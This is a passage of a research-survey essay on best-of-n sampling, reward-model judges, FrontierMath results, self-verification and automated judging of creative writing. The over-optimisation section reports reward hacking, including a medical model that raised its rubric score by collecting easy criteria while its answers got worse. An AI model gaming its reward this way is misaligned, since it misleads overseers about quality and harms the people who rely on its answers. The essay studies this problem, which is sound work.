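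With very many samples, only the strictest end of the curve affects accuracy. If the curve leaves the origin with slope r, accuracy approaches rp/(rp + 1 − p), which is the earlier ceiling with r in place of t/f. With two samples, accuracy depends on the area under the whole curve, which equals the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. The second sample raises accuracy by 2p(1 − p)(area − 1/2). If p is 0.3 and the area is 0.8, accuracy rises from 30% to about 43%.

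The area under a judge's ROC curve reveals little about the curve's slope at the origin, so good results with a few samples are weak evidence of good results with many. For any judge whose accuracy levels off below 100%, Dorner and colleagues show that other possible judges would perform almost identically up to any chosen number of samples but eventually reach 0% or 100% accuracy. Real judges diverge less. On one school arithmetic question, several judges did about equally well with up to three samples and then separated. Across the full set of questions, a judge with 4 billion parameters initially matched one with 32 billion but fell behind as the number of samples grew.

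### Over-optimisation

Drawing more samples can also make the result worse. Over-optimisation means raising a judge's score so far that true quality stops improving or falls. Cobbe and colleagues found this beyond about 400 solutions per arithmetic problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the classic description. Because human ratings would have cost too much, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used these to pick samples, and checked the picks against the gold scores.

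For best-of-n, the average gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far selection has shifted the output from what the model usually writes, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how fast the improvement fades. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain reaches 1 at about 150 samples and falls to 0.75 by about 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data from up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data improved results. A larger generating model gained less from selection but did not over-optimise more.

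The selection-gain formula cannot produce such a fall, because m(n) never decreases. Gao and colleagues inferred that their reward models' errors were not simply independent normal noise.

Earlier work found no clear rule for how the gain from selection depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the peak gain grows as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge. They trained judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and had them choose from up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The rule fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest judge. Under either rule, extra data brings sharply diminishing returns; going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. Their theory also implies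 that the number of samples per prompt should grow with the training data, because a judge trained on few comparisons can choose from only a small number of samples before over-optimisation becomes a risk.

Written criteria do not remove the problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a medical model rewarded for its total score on a rubric, a list of criteria, made up for the critical items it missed by collecting easy ones. Its answers covered more of the criteria but were less appropriate than the untrained model's, as measured by physicians' criteria kept out of training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests one reason. Most rubric points reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and few penalise errors. As scores on such items rose, answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims, though this evidence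 is correlational.

### When the normal model misleads

Whether a large search helps or harms depends on how the judge's very highest scores relate to actual quality. With 64 samples, the winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution almost half the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses how different kinds of judging error affect selection in this top range, assuming that quality has an upper limit.

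| Judge's errors | Average quality of the pick as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps improving |
| Laplace, with somewhat more large errors | Levels off above the average sample |
| Heavy-tailed, with many more extreme errors | Improves, then returns to the average |
| Normal, but largest on poor samples | Can fall below the average |

An extremely high score can come from an excellent sample, a large error or both. When errors are normally distributed, large ones are rare enough that the highest scores still tend to go to excellent samples. When errors are heavy-tailed, huge ones are common enough to produce the highest scores by themselves, so those scores carry almost no information about quality. In the last row, the judge's scores are most erratic for poor samples, so with enough samples the highest scores go to poor ones. This can happen even when the judge's pairwise accuracy is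 high. In one simulation where extra samples did harm, the judge still had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

Right-or-wrong tasks can behave in the same way. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both sets of scores are normal, the averages decide small contests and the spreads decide large ones. Selection first helps and then harms when right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The best wrong answer catches up at roughly

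n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Suppose the means differ by 1 and correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7, and if they have one of 1.25, it is about 3,000. A modest error in estimating the spreads could therefore make a harmful search look safe.

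Failures of this kind seem to be uncommon at the scales researchers have tested. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, with 32 samples per prompt, and found few cases of harm, all in code generation. They also induced a failure by showing a reward model answers to MATH-500 without the questions. Accuracy peaked at 4 samples and had dropped by 6 points at 256. With the questions included, they found no statistically clear decline. Tests with 32 samples don't establish what would happen with thousands. However, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, best-of-n raises the judge's score only slowly as n grows, and so avoids the most severe failures possible in reinforcement learning.

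Even a small search can turn up samples that the judge scores far too high. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a language model scored 32 ordinary solutions to each programming problem in a set. On 13% of the problems where solutions differed in quality, at least one solution had a true score of 0.2 or less but a judge score of 0.8 or more.

A judge may also recognise decent samples but be unable to pick out the outstanding ones. Suppose it ranks the bottom 90% of samples perfectly, places the top 10% above them, and orders that top group at random. It errs only when both samples in a pair come from the top group, so its pairwise accuracy is 99.5%. The conversion formula would predict a best-of-100 gain of 2.51 standard deviations. The actual gain is 1.75, which a perfect judge would get from about 16 samples, and drawing more than 100 adds almost nothing. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues similarly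 that reward models' accuracy among the best responses determines performance. Only one random pair in a hundred consists of two samples from the top 10%, so random pairs seldom test this accuracy. Anyone who saw only this judge's picks would usually underestimate the model's best work.

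## When answers can be checked, does occasional success become routine?

Mathematics and programming provide the clearest test of the preview argument because software can often check answers with very little compute. Researchers can record which problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, then see whether later models solve them on the first try. On the available evidence, they usually do. But later models have also solved many problems that no earlier attempt had, and someone without an answer key often can't identify the occasional success.

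### What GPT-5 solved in 32 attempts

Epoch AI, a research group, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 consists of research-level problems. The model submits its answer as a short program, and software compares the program's output with a stored answer.

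Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports the results of up to 32 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5 at each of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3.

| Attempts per problem | Coverage | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

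Each doubling of the number of runs added about one point less coverage than the one before, and Epoch estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. To check this, Epoch sampled GPT-5 100 more times on each of ten problems that no run had solved, and it solved none of them. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 could solve many of the remaining problems once in a few dozen attempts, but it might still solve some of them more rarely. In Epoch's example, a model that gets each of ten steps right half the time would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem.

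Epoch then pooled these runs with 95 others from several developers' models. Together they solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The models mostly solved the same ones. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other run did, while ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14 such problems. Epoch guessed that even running all these models endlessly would solve less than 70% of the problems.

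Epoch argued that the 57% was a better guide to future performance than the 29%. If a model can find the right ideas for a problem even once, a later model is more likely to solve it reliably. This reasoning holds only where guessing almost never succeeds. On a multiple-choice test, a model that guessed enough times would eventually get every question right. FrontierMath answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated exact expressions, so a correct one is strong evidence that the model did something right.

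Epoch also proposed a test. It projected that a model would reach 70% in the first half of 2026, at which point one could count how much of the improvement came from the 57% of problems that some model had already solved. If all of it came from those problems, models had only become more reliable, but if much of it came from other problems, they had become able to do something new.

### What later models solved

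Scores on Tiers 1 to 3 rose quickly. OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to some of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro's score as 52% on those problems and 42% on the ones Epoch holds back. A large difference might have suggested that the model had memorised solutions, but this one was not statistically significant. Overall, GPT-5.4 Pro solved about half the problems in one attempt, slightly more than GPT-5 had solved in 32 attempts. This was still below 57%, so all of the progress up to that point could have come from greater reliability.

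In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but the benchmark had changed by then. In May, Epoch AI had announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The repaired version addressed errors in 42% of the full set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five.

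The errors make the proposed test hard to carry out. The repaired set has 285 private problems in these tiers, so 87% is about 248. GPT-5 had solved 85 in a single run, and the pooled runs had solved another 80. Those 80 could account for at most about half of the 163 additional problems Fable 5 solved. At least 83 were problems that no model had been credited with solving in October 2025. But Epoch has corrected 123 problems since then, enough to explain all 83, because a model that answered a faulty problem correctly in 2025 would usually have been marked wrong. Epoch's estimate of a ceiling had allowed for errors in only 10% of problems, so wrong answers in the key may explain part of the models' apparent limit. Epoch does not seem to have published the breakdown it proposed for these tiers.

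The record for Tier 4 is more informative, because Epoch AI tracked which problems each new model was the first to solve. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* comparison found that a group of models with large computing budgets re-solved all eight problems that any earlier model had solved. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gave figures for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch's post on GPT-5.4 includes enough data to calculate the same figures for GPT-5.4 Pro.

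| Model, one attempt | Solved, of 48 | Some earlier model had solved | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 | 17 | 1 |

Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, models had solved 13 of the 48 problems at least once. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 (85%) but only 4 of the other 35 (11%), so an earlier success was a very good sign that GPT-5.2 Pro would succeed. The earlier success itself may not have helped, because a weak model is more likely to solve an easier problem once, and a strong model is more likely to solve it routinely.

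The answer to Epoch's question about the source of progress is more mixed. The previous record was 19%, or 9 problems, all necessarily among the 13. GPT-5.2 Pro gained a net two problems among those solved before and four that no earlier run had solved. GPT-5.4 Pro solved three more than GPT-5.2 Pro, but only one of its 18 was new. For that problem, the model seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. These numbers are very small, and the split also depends on the number of earlier runs, since each extra run can move a problem from "new" to "solved before".

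In September 2026, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the repaired version of Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. Later that month, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reported that Astra had also solved the last problem that no model had solved before.

The FrontierMath results therefore support only one direction of the preview argument. If a model had solved a problem even once, later models were likely to solve it routinely, but more than a hundred runs without a solution were poor evidence that models would still be unable to solve a problem a year later.

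### Forecasting from very rare successes

Epoch argues qualitatively that some success now makes reliable success later more likely. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast this numerically. They wanted to measure the difference between a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one that never succeeds. A benchmark that allows one attempt per problem gives both a score of zero.

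Their method, PassUntil, draws samples for a problem, checks each one immediately, and stops after one or two successes. It estimates the success rate by dividing the number of successes by the number of samples drawn. They limited sampling to 100,000 draws.

The forecast starts from a regularity in pretraining. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct one, and average loss falls predictably as models grow. The probability of writing a whole correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the loss on each of those tokens falls towards zero at the same rate, the success rate P of a model with N parameters is

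P = exp(−c × N^(−α)),

where c reflects the difficulty of the problem and α how fast larger models improve. Taking logarithms twice gives log(−log P) = log c − α log N, which is a straight line when plotted against log N. Researchers can fit the line to small models and extend it to a larger one.

Suppose a small model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and a model ten times larger succeeds once in 1,000. The formula predicts success rates of 1.6%, 8% and 22% after one, two and three further tenfold increases in size. On an ordinary benchmark, the first two models would both appear unable to do the task.

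Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted curves to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used those curves to predict the success rate of the largest.

| Task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (first series) | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| Programming (second series) | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Working out dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
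| Naming films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The first prediction was off by 0.05% of the true value, but the last was off by 19%, so the near-perfect match was probably partly luck. The researchers fitted a separate curve to each problem, and for problems too hard to give usable success rates, they used the models' loss on the known answer. The largest model was also only 1.6 times the size of the next one, a much shorter extrapolation than from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

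Some abilities did not follow the formula. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt, success rates rose increasingly fast as models grew, so a line fitted to small models would have underestimated how often large ones succeed. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest, though they tested the idea only loosely, that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that one which contributes almost nothing in small models can dominate in large ones.

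Brown and colleagues found a related pattern when they compared models of different sizes from the same family. The models' coverage curves had nearly the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of the number of samples, but they started at different points. Moving to a larger model was therefore roughly like multiplying the number of samples by a constant. If the constant is 20, for example, the larger model solves about as many problems in one attempt as the smaller one solves at least once in 20 attempts. This is the most literal form of the preview argument, but the models were trained in similar ways, and the pattern may not hold when training methods change.

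A rare correct answer is evidence of a model's ability only if the model reached it through sound reasoning rather than luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 pieces of reasoning that had led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to correct answers on school arithmetic problems, and judged over 90% of them sound. Excluding one problem with a wrong answer key, 11 of the 12 from problems the model solved less than 10% of the time were sound. Other coverage figures deserve more suspicion. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt, but solved 57% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so a good part of that 57% may be luck.

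All of these methods need automatic checking. Nobody could read 100,000 attempts at each problem, and with successes this rare, any judge that wasn't nearly perfect would accept more wrong answers than right ones.

### Without an answer key

Epoch could count GPT-5's occasional successes only because it had the answers, and a mathematician working on a new problem wouldn't have them. Software can check a formal proof even when nobody knows the answer in advance. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, each written in the language of the proof checker Lean so that software can confirm a proof or disproof. Few questions are written this way, and for the rest someone or something has to choose among the attempts.

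Selection stalled here in Brown and colleagues' experiments. Coverage kept rising, but majority voting, reward-model scores and a vote weighted by those scores all levelled off by about 100 samples. Majority voting can't avoid this. If the right answer turns up once in 1,000 samples and a wrong one turns up 300 times, further sampling only makes the wrong one more certain to win. A reward model can in principle recognise a lone correct answer, but the one Brown and colleagues used did little better than majority voting, even though it ranked highly on a standard test of judging reasoning.

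Newer models have the same difficulty. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain gave two models 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem and then chose one itself. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct solution for 54.7% of the problems but chose a correct one for only 41.9%. Jain calculates that self-selection achieved 36% of the possible improvement over a single draw, which implies a single-draw rate of about 35%. The self-selection gain was therefore about 7 points and the selection shortfall about 13. Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43% of its possible improvement.

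The model that was better at generating solutions had the larger shortfall, and Jain concludes that the problem grows with capability. Two models from different companies are weak evidence for a trend, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They followed models through training and found that models that got better at solving a task did not get correspondingly better at checking their own solutions to it.

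Jain also tried outside judges. Compared with self-selection, a stronger model from another company raised the success rate by 3.5 points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. Since the test had 86 problems, those differences are only three problems and two problems. Jain nonetheless describes the shortfall as a structural ceiling on how far a model can improve using its own judgement. Other researchers have found that the ceiling moves when they put more effort into judging.

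### How much does better judging help?

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions per question and check each one up to 50 times, for as many as 10,000 checks per question. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a formal-looking argument, with a theorem, lemmas and proofs, and looked for mistakes. When the leading candidates had similar scores but different answers, the model compared them directly to find where they diverged.

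| Test | One attempt | Most common of 200 | Self-verified pick from 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench, mathematics | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench, reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1 and only one solution gave the right answer, 601, so voting could not have found it. Self-verification gave the correct solution a score of 98%, while no solution that answered 1 scored above 36%.

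More surprisingly, Zhao and colleagues found that selection became more accurate as the pool grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong answers that might fool the judge. They looked only at questions where at least one sample was correct and voting got the answer wrong. They call the effect implicit scaling and explain it by differences among correct solutions. Some reach the right answer despite a gap or a slip, while others are clear and complete. A larger pool is more likely to contain a clear solution, which is easier to verify. The ceiling for right-or-wrong answers described earlier doesn't predict this effect because it assumes that a judge accepts all correct solutions at the same rate.

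Implicit scaling is encouraging for the preview argument because a model's best samples may also be the easiest to recognise. But Zhao and colleagues ran each test only once because of the expense, and found that models were remarkably poor at verification without these special procedures. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried self-verification, using 100 samples per question from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. On each of four tests, accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the model's first-sample accuracy.

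Saad-Falcon and colleagues had far more success with a system called Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and language-model judges. Simply averaging the scores of ten leading reward models hardly helped, because some were much better than others. Weaver instead estimates how reliable each judge is, almost without using known answers, by looking at how often the judges agree. If judges i and j make independent mistakes, the chance that both accept a sample is

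p × t_i × t_j + (1 − p) × f_i × f_j,

where p is the share of samples that are right, and t and f are the rates at which each judge accepts right and wrong ones. Each judge's overall acceptance rate gives another equation. A small set of labelled questions, about 1% of the test, provides p, and with enough judges the equations determine all the remaining rates. Weaver discards the worst judges and gives the reliable ones more weight.

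| Method, Llama 3.3 70B | Average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|
| First sample | 68.4% |
| Most common answer of 100 | 72.2% |
| Weaver's pick from 100 | 87.7% |
| Coverage of 100 | 91.9% |

Weaver achieved 82% of the possible improvement, compared with the 36% that Jain found for GPT-5.4-mini. It brought the model slightly above the 86.7% that o3-mini, a later OpenAI model trained for reasoning, averaged in one attempt. On these tests, careful selection from an ordinary model's answers did preview the typical output of a more advanced model.

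The comparison with Jain makes Weaver look somewhat better than it should. Three of the four tests are multiple-choice, where lucky guesses count towards coverage and the judges have only a few answers to choose among. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver had trouble on competition problems with very few correct samples, which are more like Jain's problems. The assumption that judges make mistakes independently is also doubtful, since Iyengar often found several judges accepting the same wrong answer. Weaver seems to work well despite this, but where judges tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement would make them look more reliable than they are.

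Weaver's advantage may come largely from using judges that are mostly different models from the one that wrote the answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by unrelated models. The more similar two models' answers were, the less one gained from the other's checking. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Checking helped more on mathematical and logical tasks than on others.

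Part of the reason may be that recent models already check their work before they answer. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, both families trained for reasoning, compared with 1% to 2% in two older families. A second round of checking by the same model would then add little. If so, a small gain from self-selection can be a sign of progress, because the typical answer already includes some of the improvement that selection used to add.

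### Recalling facts

Anyone with a reference book can easily check a fact, but a model relying on its memory can't test a half-remembered date by working through the steps. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues found that self-selection added almost nothing on trivia questions. Davidson and colleagues, however, found that models could often recognise facts they couldn't recall. The difference depends partly on how much the model has read about the fact.

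When Davidson and colleagues trained models on invented facts, recall usually caught up with recognition once a model had seen a fact often enough. They could not tell from the training loss when the gap between the two opened or closed. Later training on unrelated facts could bring the gap back, because recall collapsed while recognition declined slowly.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in commercial models, using stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. People write a lot about stock prices but almost nothing about old lottery draws. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did best on recent and widely reported facts, where they could both recall and recognise the answer. With older or more obscure facts, they recognised answers more reliably than they recalled them, and with the most obscure they could do neither. The models never fully mastered the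 lottery numbers for any year. More reasoning before answering made no meaningful difference to recall.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When Davidson and colleagues proposed a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, sampling until it accepted one would raise accuracy from 50% to about 87%. They did not test this, and the real gain would probably be much smaller, because models have more trouble rejecting their own errors.

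Recognition still has some value for predicting recall. In the controlled experiments, a model that could recognise a fact could usually recall it soon afterwards, provided it kept seeing that fact in training. A model that solves a hard mathematics problem once has shown that it can put together the necessary steps, and general improvements in reasoning can help it succeed more often. But better reasoning can't make a model recall an obscure basketball score that it hasn't read often enough.

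## Who or what can judge open-ended writing?

The quality of a story can't be looked up the way a basketball score can, so a judge picking the best of a hundred stories has to know what readers value in fiction. General-purpose language models are poor at predicting which of two competent pieces readers will prefer. Some models trained on human choices are much better at it. Readers also disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can do.

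### Choosing between two competent pieces

A judge without taste can do well on many standard tests by spotting faults such as factual errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses designed to prevent this. Two creative-writing instructors drafted tasks in 51 categories, from poems and science fiction to product reviews and eulogies. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every task, and a filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or ignoring the task.

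Eleven trained annotators scored responses from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative and good enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair of responses only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not very different. Guessing at random would match the annotators' preference 50% of the time.

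| Judge | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| 14 general-purpose models, average | 53.9% |
| Best general-purpose model, English | 68.7% |
| 7 reward models, average | 58.2% |
| Best reward model, English | 81.8% |
| Best reward model, Chinese | 73.3% |

The four reward models that output a score directly averaged only 52.7%. The other three write out their reasoning before they choose, and the paper credits this for the best model's success. That model's particular training seems a likelier cause, though the experiment did not isolate its effect. A related reward model of the same size also reasons first, but it reached only 56.8% in English. General-purpose models built for reasoning had no consistent advantage either, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English.

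By the conversion given earlier, 53.9% accuracy would yield a best-of-100 gain of about 0.3 standard deviations, and 81.8% would yield about 2.1. Both figures are probably too high for ordinary samples, because the pieces in these pairs differed clearly in quality. The preferred English pieces averaged 2.9 on the annotators' scale and the others 1.6. The researchers also matched lengths only roughly. The preferred English pieces averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, although the medians were closer (962 and 792). A judge that favoured longer pieces might therefore have gained some accuracy.

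Some of the models' errors look systematic. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 general-purpose models agreed with the annotators less than half the time, and the average was 32%. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 23 pairs of English scripts, but the models seem to have favored something the annotators disliked.

Giving the judge a rubric does not fix this. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LongJudgeBench, which tests judges on long documents. Its creative-writing part reuses a sample of WritingPreferenceBench pairs, so it adds newer judges and a rubric but no independent human preferences. Eight judges agreed with the annotators on 51% to 64% of these pairs. Adding a rubric left their average almost unchanged, at about 58%. On a set of research reports, by contrast, rubrics raised average accuracy from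 55% to 71%.

Chen and colleagues also showed each creative pair in both orders. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, changed its choice after the swap on 79% of pairs, so it mostly chose by position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its choice on 62%. A pair with a reversed choice counts as half right, so DeepSeek's overall accuracy of 58% implies that it was right on about 72% of the pairs where its choice stayed the same. Kimi-K2.6 reversed its choice on only 11% of pairs but was right on about 57% of the rest. Asking twice and ignoring reversed choices would therefore help with some judges, although the remaining choices can still be wrong.

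### A preference for machine-written stories

Model judges can also favour machine-written text over human writing when people see little difference between them. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories by Reddit users with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and one open-source language model rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who or what had written them.

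People gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated the AI stories significantly higher on only two of the eleven qualities, authenticity and elaboration, while the model judge rated them significantly higher on all eleven.

For best-of-n, the judge's failure to tell the AI stories apart is a worse problem than its bias. It gave every AI story full marks for creativity, originality and four other qualities, so a selector using those scores would have to choose among the AI stories at random. The judge's ratings of the human stories varied more but had little relation to people's ratings, and the rank correlation for surprise was 0.01. Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, and asking it to compare stories directly might have produced finer distinctions.

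A judge can also fail after performing well on earlier stories. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a judge that combined several open models. The researchers chose this combination because its ratings correlated at 0.646 with human ratings of an older set of stories. They then gave it 60 new pairs of stories, each with one by a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and one by an earlier or less specialised model from the same company. The judge scored the reasoning model's story higher in 59 pairs, but seven student readers preferred that story in only 55% of their votes.

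The judge gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (the correlation between sentence length and score was −0.70), and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. This is only a correlation, but it suggests how selection could go wrong. When all the candidates come from one model, a general bias toward machine prose raises every score equally and doesn't affect which sample is chosen, but a bias toward short sentences does, because sentence length varies between samples.

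The same conflict appears in literary translation. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compares human and AI translations of 15 recent novels. Readers significantly preferred the human versions when they read closely, but the AI versions scored higher on automatic quality measures.

### How much of taste fits into written criteria?

Perhaps judges do badly on fiction because they lack the right criteria. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested how much criteria can help. They collected past decisions, such as which stories Reddit users upvoted, which papers reviewers accepted and which code changes maintainers merged.

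The CreativePreferences dataset covers 2.8 million texts in seven fields and 317 million judgements. Most judgements come from totals of votes, likes and similar reactions, including about 219 million reactions to news organisations' tweets. About 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews or votes.

Spangher and colleagues built three kinds of predictor for these decisions. The first used only programs that checked features such as paragraph structure. The second added written criteria, such as whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages. A language model scored each text on each criterion, and a trained model combined the scores. The third, which they call the full taste model, was a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, trained directly on the texts and people's choices. It could also use the criteria scores.

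They measured each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random preferred text above a random text that people did not prefer. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of preference that criteria capture is then

articulated share = (score with criteria − 0.5) / (score of taste model − 0.5).

For votes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for short fiction, this is (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 57%.

| Decision | Programs | With criteria | Taste model | Articulated share |
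|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Publisher's acceptance of novels | 0.612 | 0.744 | 0.792 | 84% |
| Wigleaf's list of the best very short fiction | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | no gap |
| Upvotes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Citations of academic papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |

Criteria captured at least 85% of shared preference in the fields of code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Shared preference here means whatever the taste model could predict, so the percentages leave out anything the model missed. Results varied more between individual tasks than between fields, and on one coding task the criteria missed 28% of shared preference.

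The taste model showed no gap over the criteria in predicting the choices of Wigleaf's editors. This could mean that the criteria capture the editors' taste completely, but no predictor did much better than guessing, so the taste model may only have failed to learn what the criteria missed. In general, the gap was smallest for expert selections and largest for community votes, and it tended to grow as more people took part in a decision.

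Programs alone captured only about 37% of the predictable preference for stories. Simple measures such as rarity are easy for a program to compute, but a study of professional writers suggests that rarity does not show whether a phrase works. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 writers to examine expressions in short passages of fiction, half of them from the *New Yorker* and most of the rest by open models. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense by itself and fitted its context. Expressions whose word sequences were rare in the models' training text were more likely to be creative. But in about 91% of their judgements of the rarest quarter of expressions, the writers did not find the expression creative.

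### Is the rest tacit knowledge?

The taste model may have beaten the criteria because it captured tacit judgement, a preference that people share but can't fully put into words. The criteria may also have been poor, or the taste model may have learned something irrelevant. Spangher and colleagues tested several such explanations.

They first looked for missing criteria. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score for story upvotes from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668. They also adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If the latest round of searching improved the score by G, and a fraction μ of the criteria it proposed were new, the estimated value still to find is at most

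G × μ / (1 − μ).

For example, a gain of 0.01 and 40% new criteria give an estimate of about 0.007. This assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria first, so one important late discovery could make the estimate wrong.

Better-worded prompts and stronger judges did not close the gap either. The researchers estimated that perfecting the prompts would add at most 0.05 to the score, and an ideal judge at most 0.031. Other ways of combining the criteria made no difference. The part of the taste model's ranking that the criteria could not reproduce still helped predict upvotes, and adding it to the criteria raised their score from 0.665 to 0.773.

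The taste model might also have learned to predict votes from things unrelated to quality, such as a story's genre or when its author posted it. After the researchers statistically adjusted for 70 such variables, its score for story upvotes fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the limit for criteria. But in ten of the thirteen tasks they examined, the adjusted model did no better than the criteria. The adjustment is deliberately severe, because it also removes real differences in quality that correlate with those variables, as when longer stories are also better. The gap for popular fiction therefore has stronger support than the paper's general claim that such gaps exist in every field.

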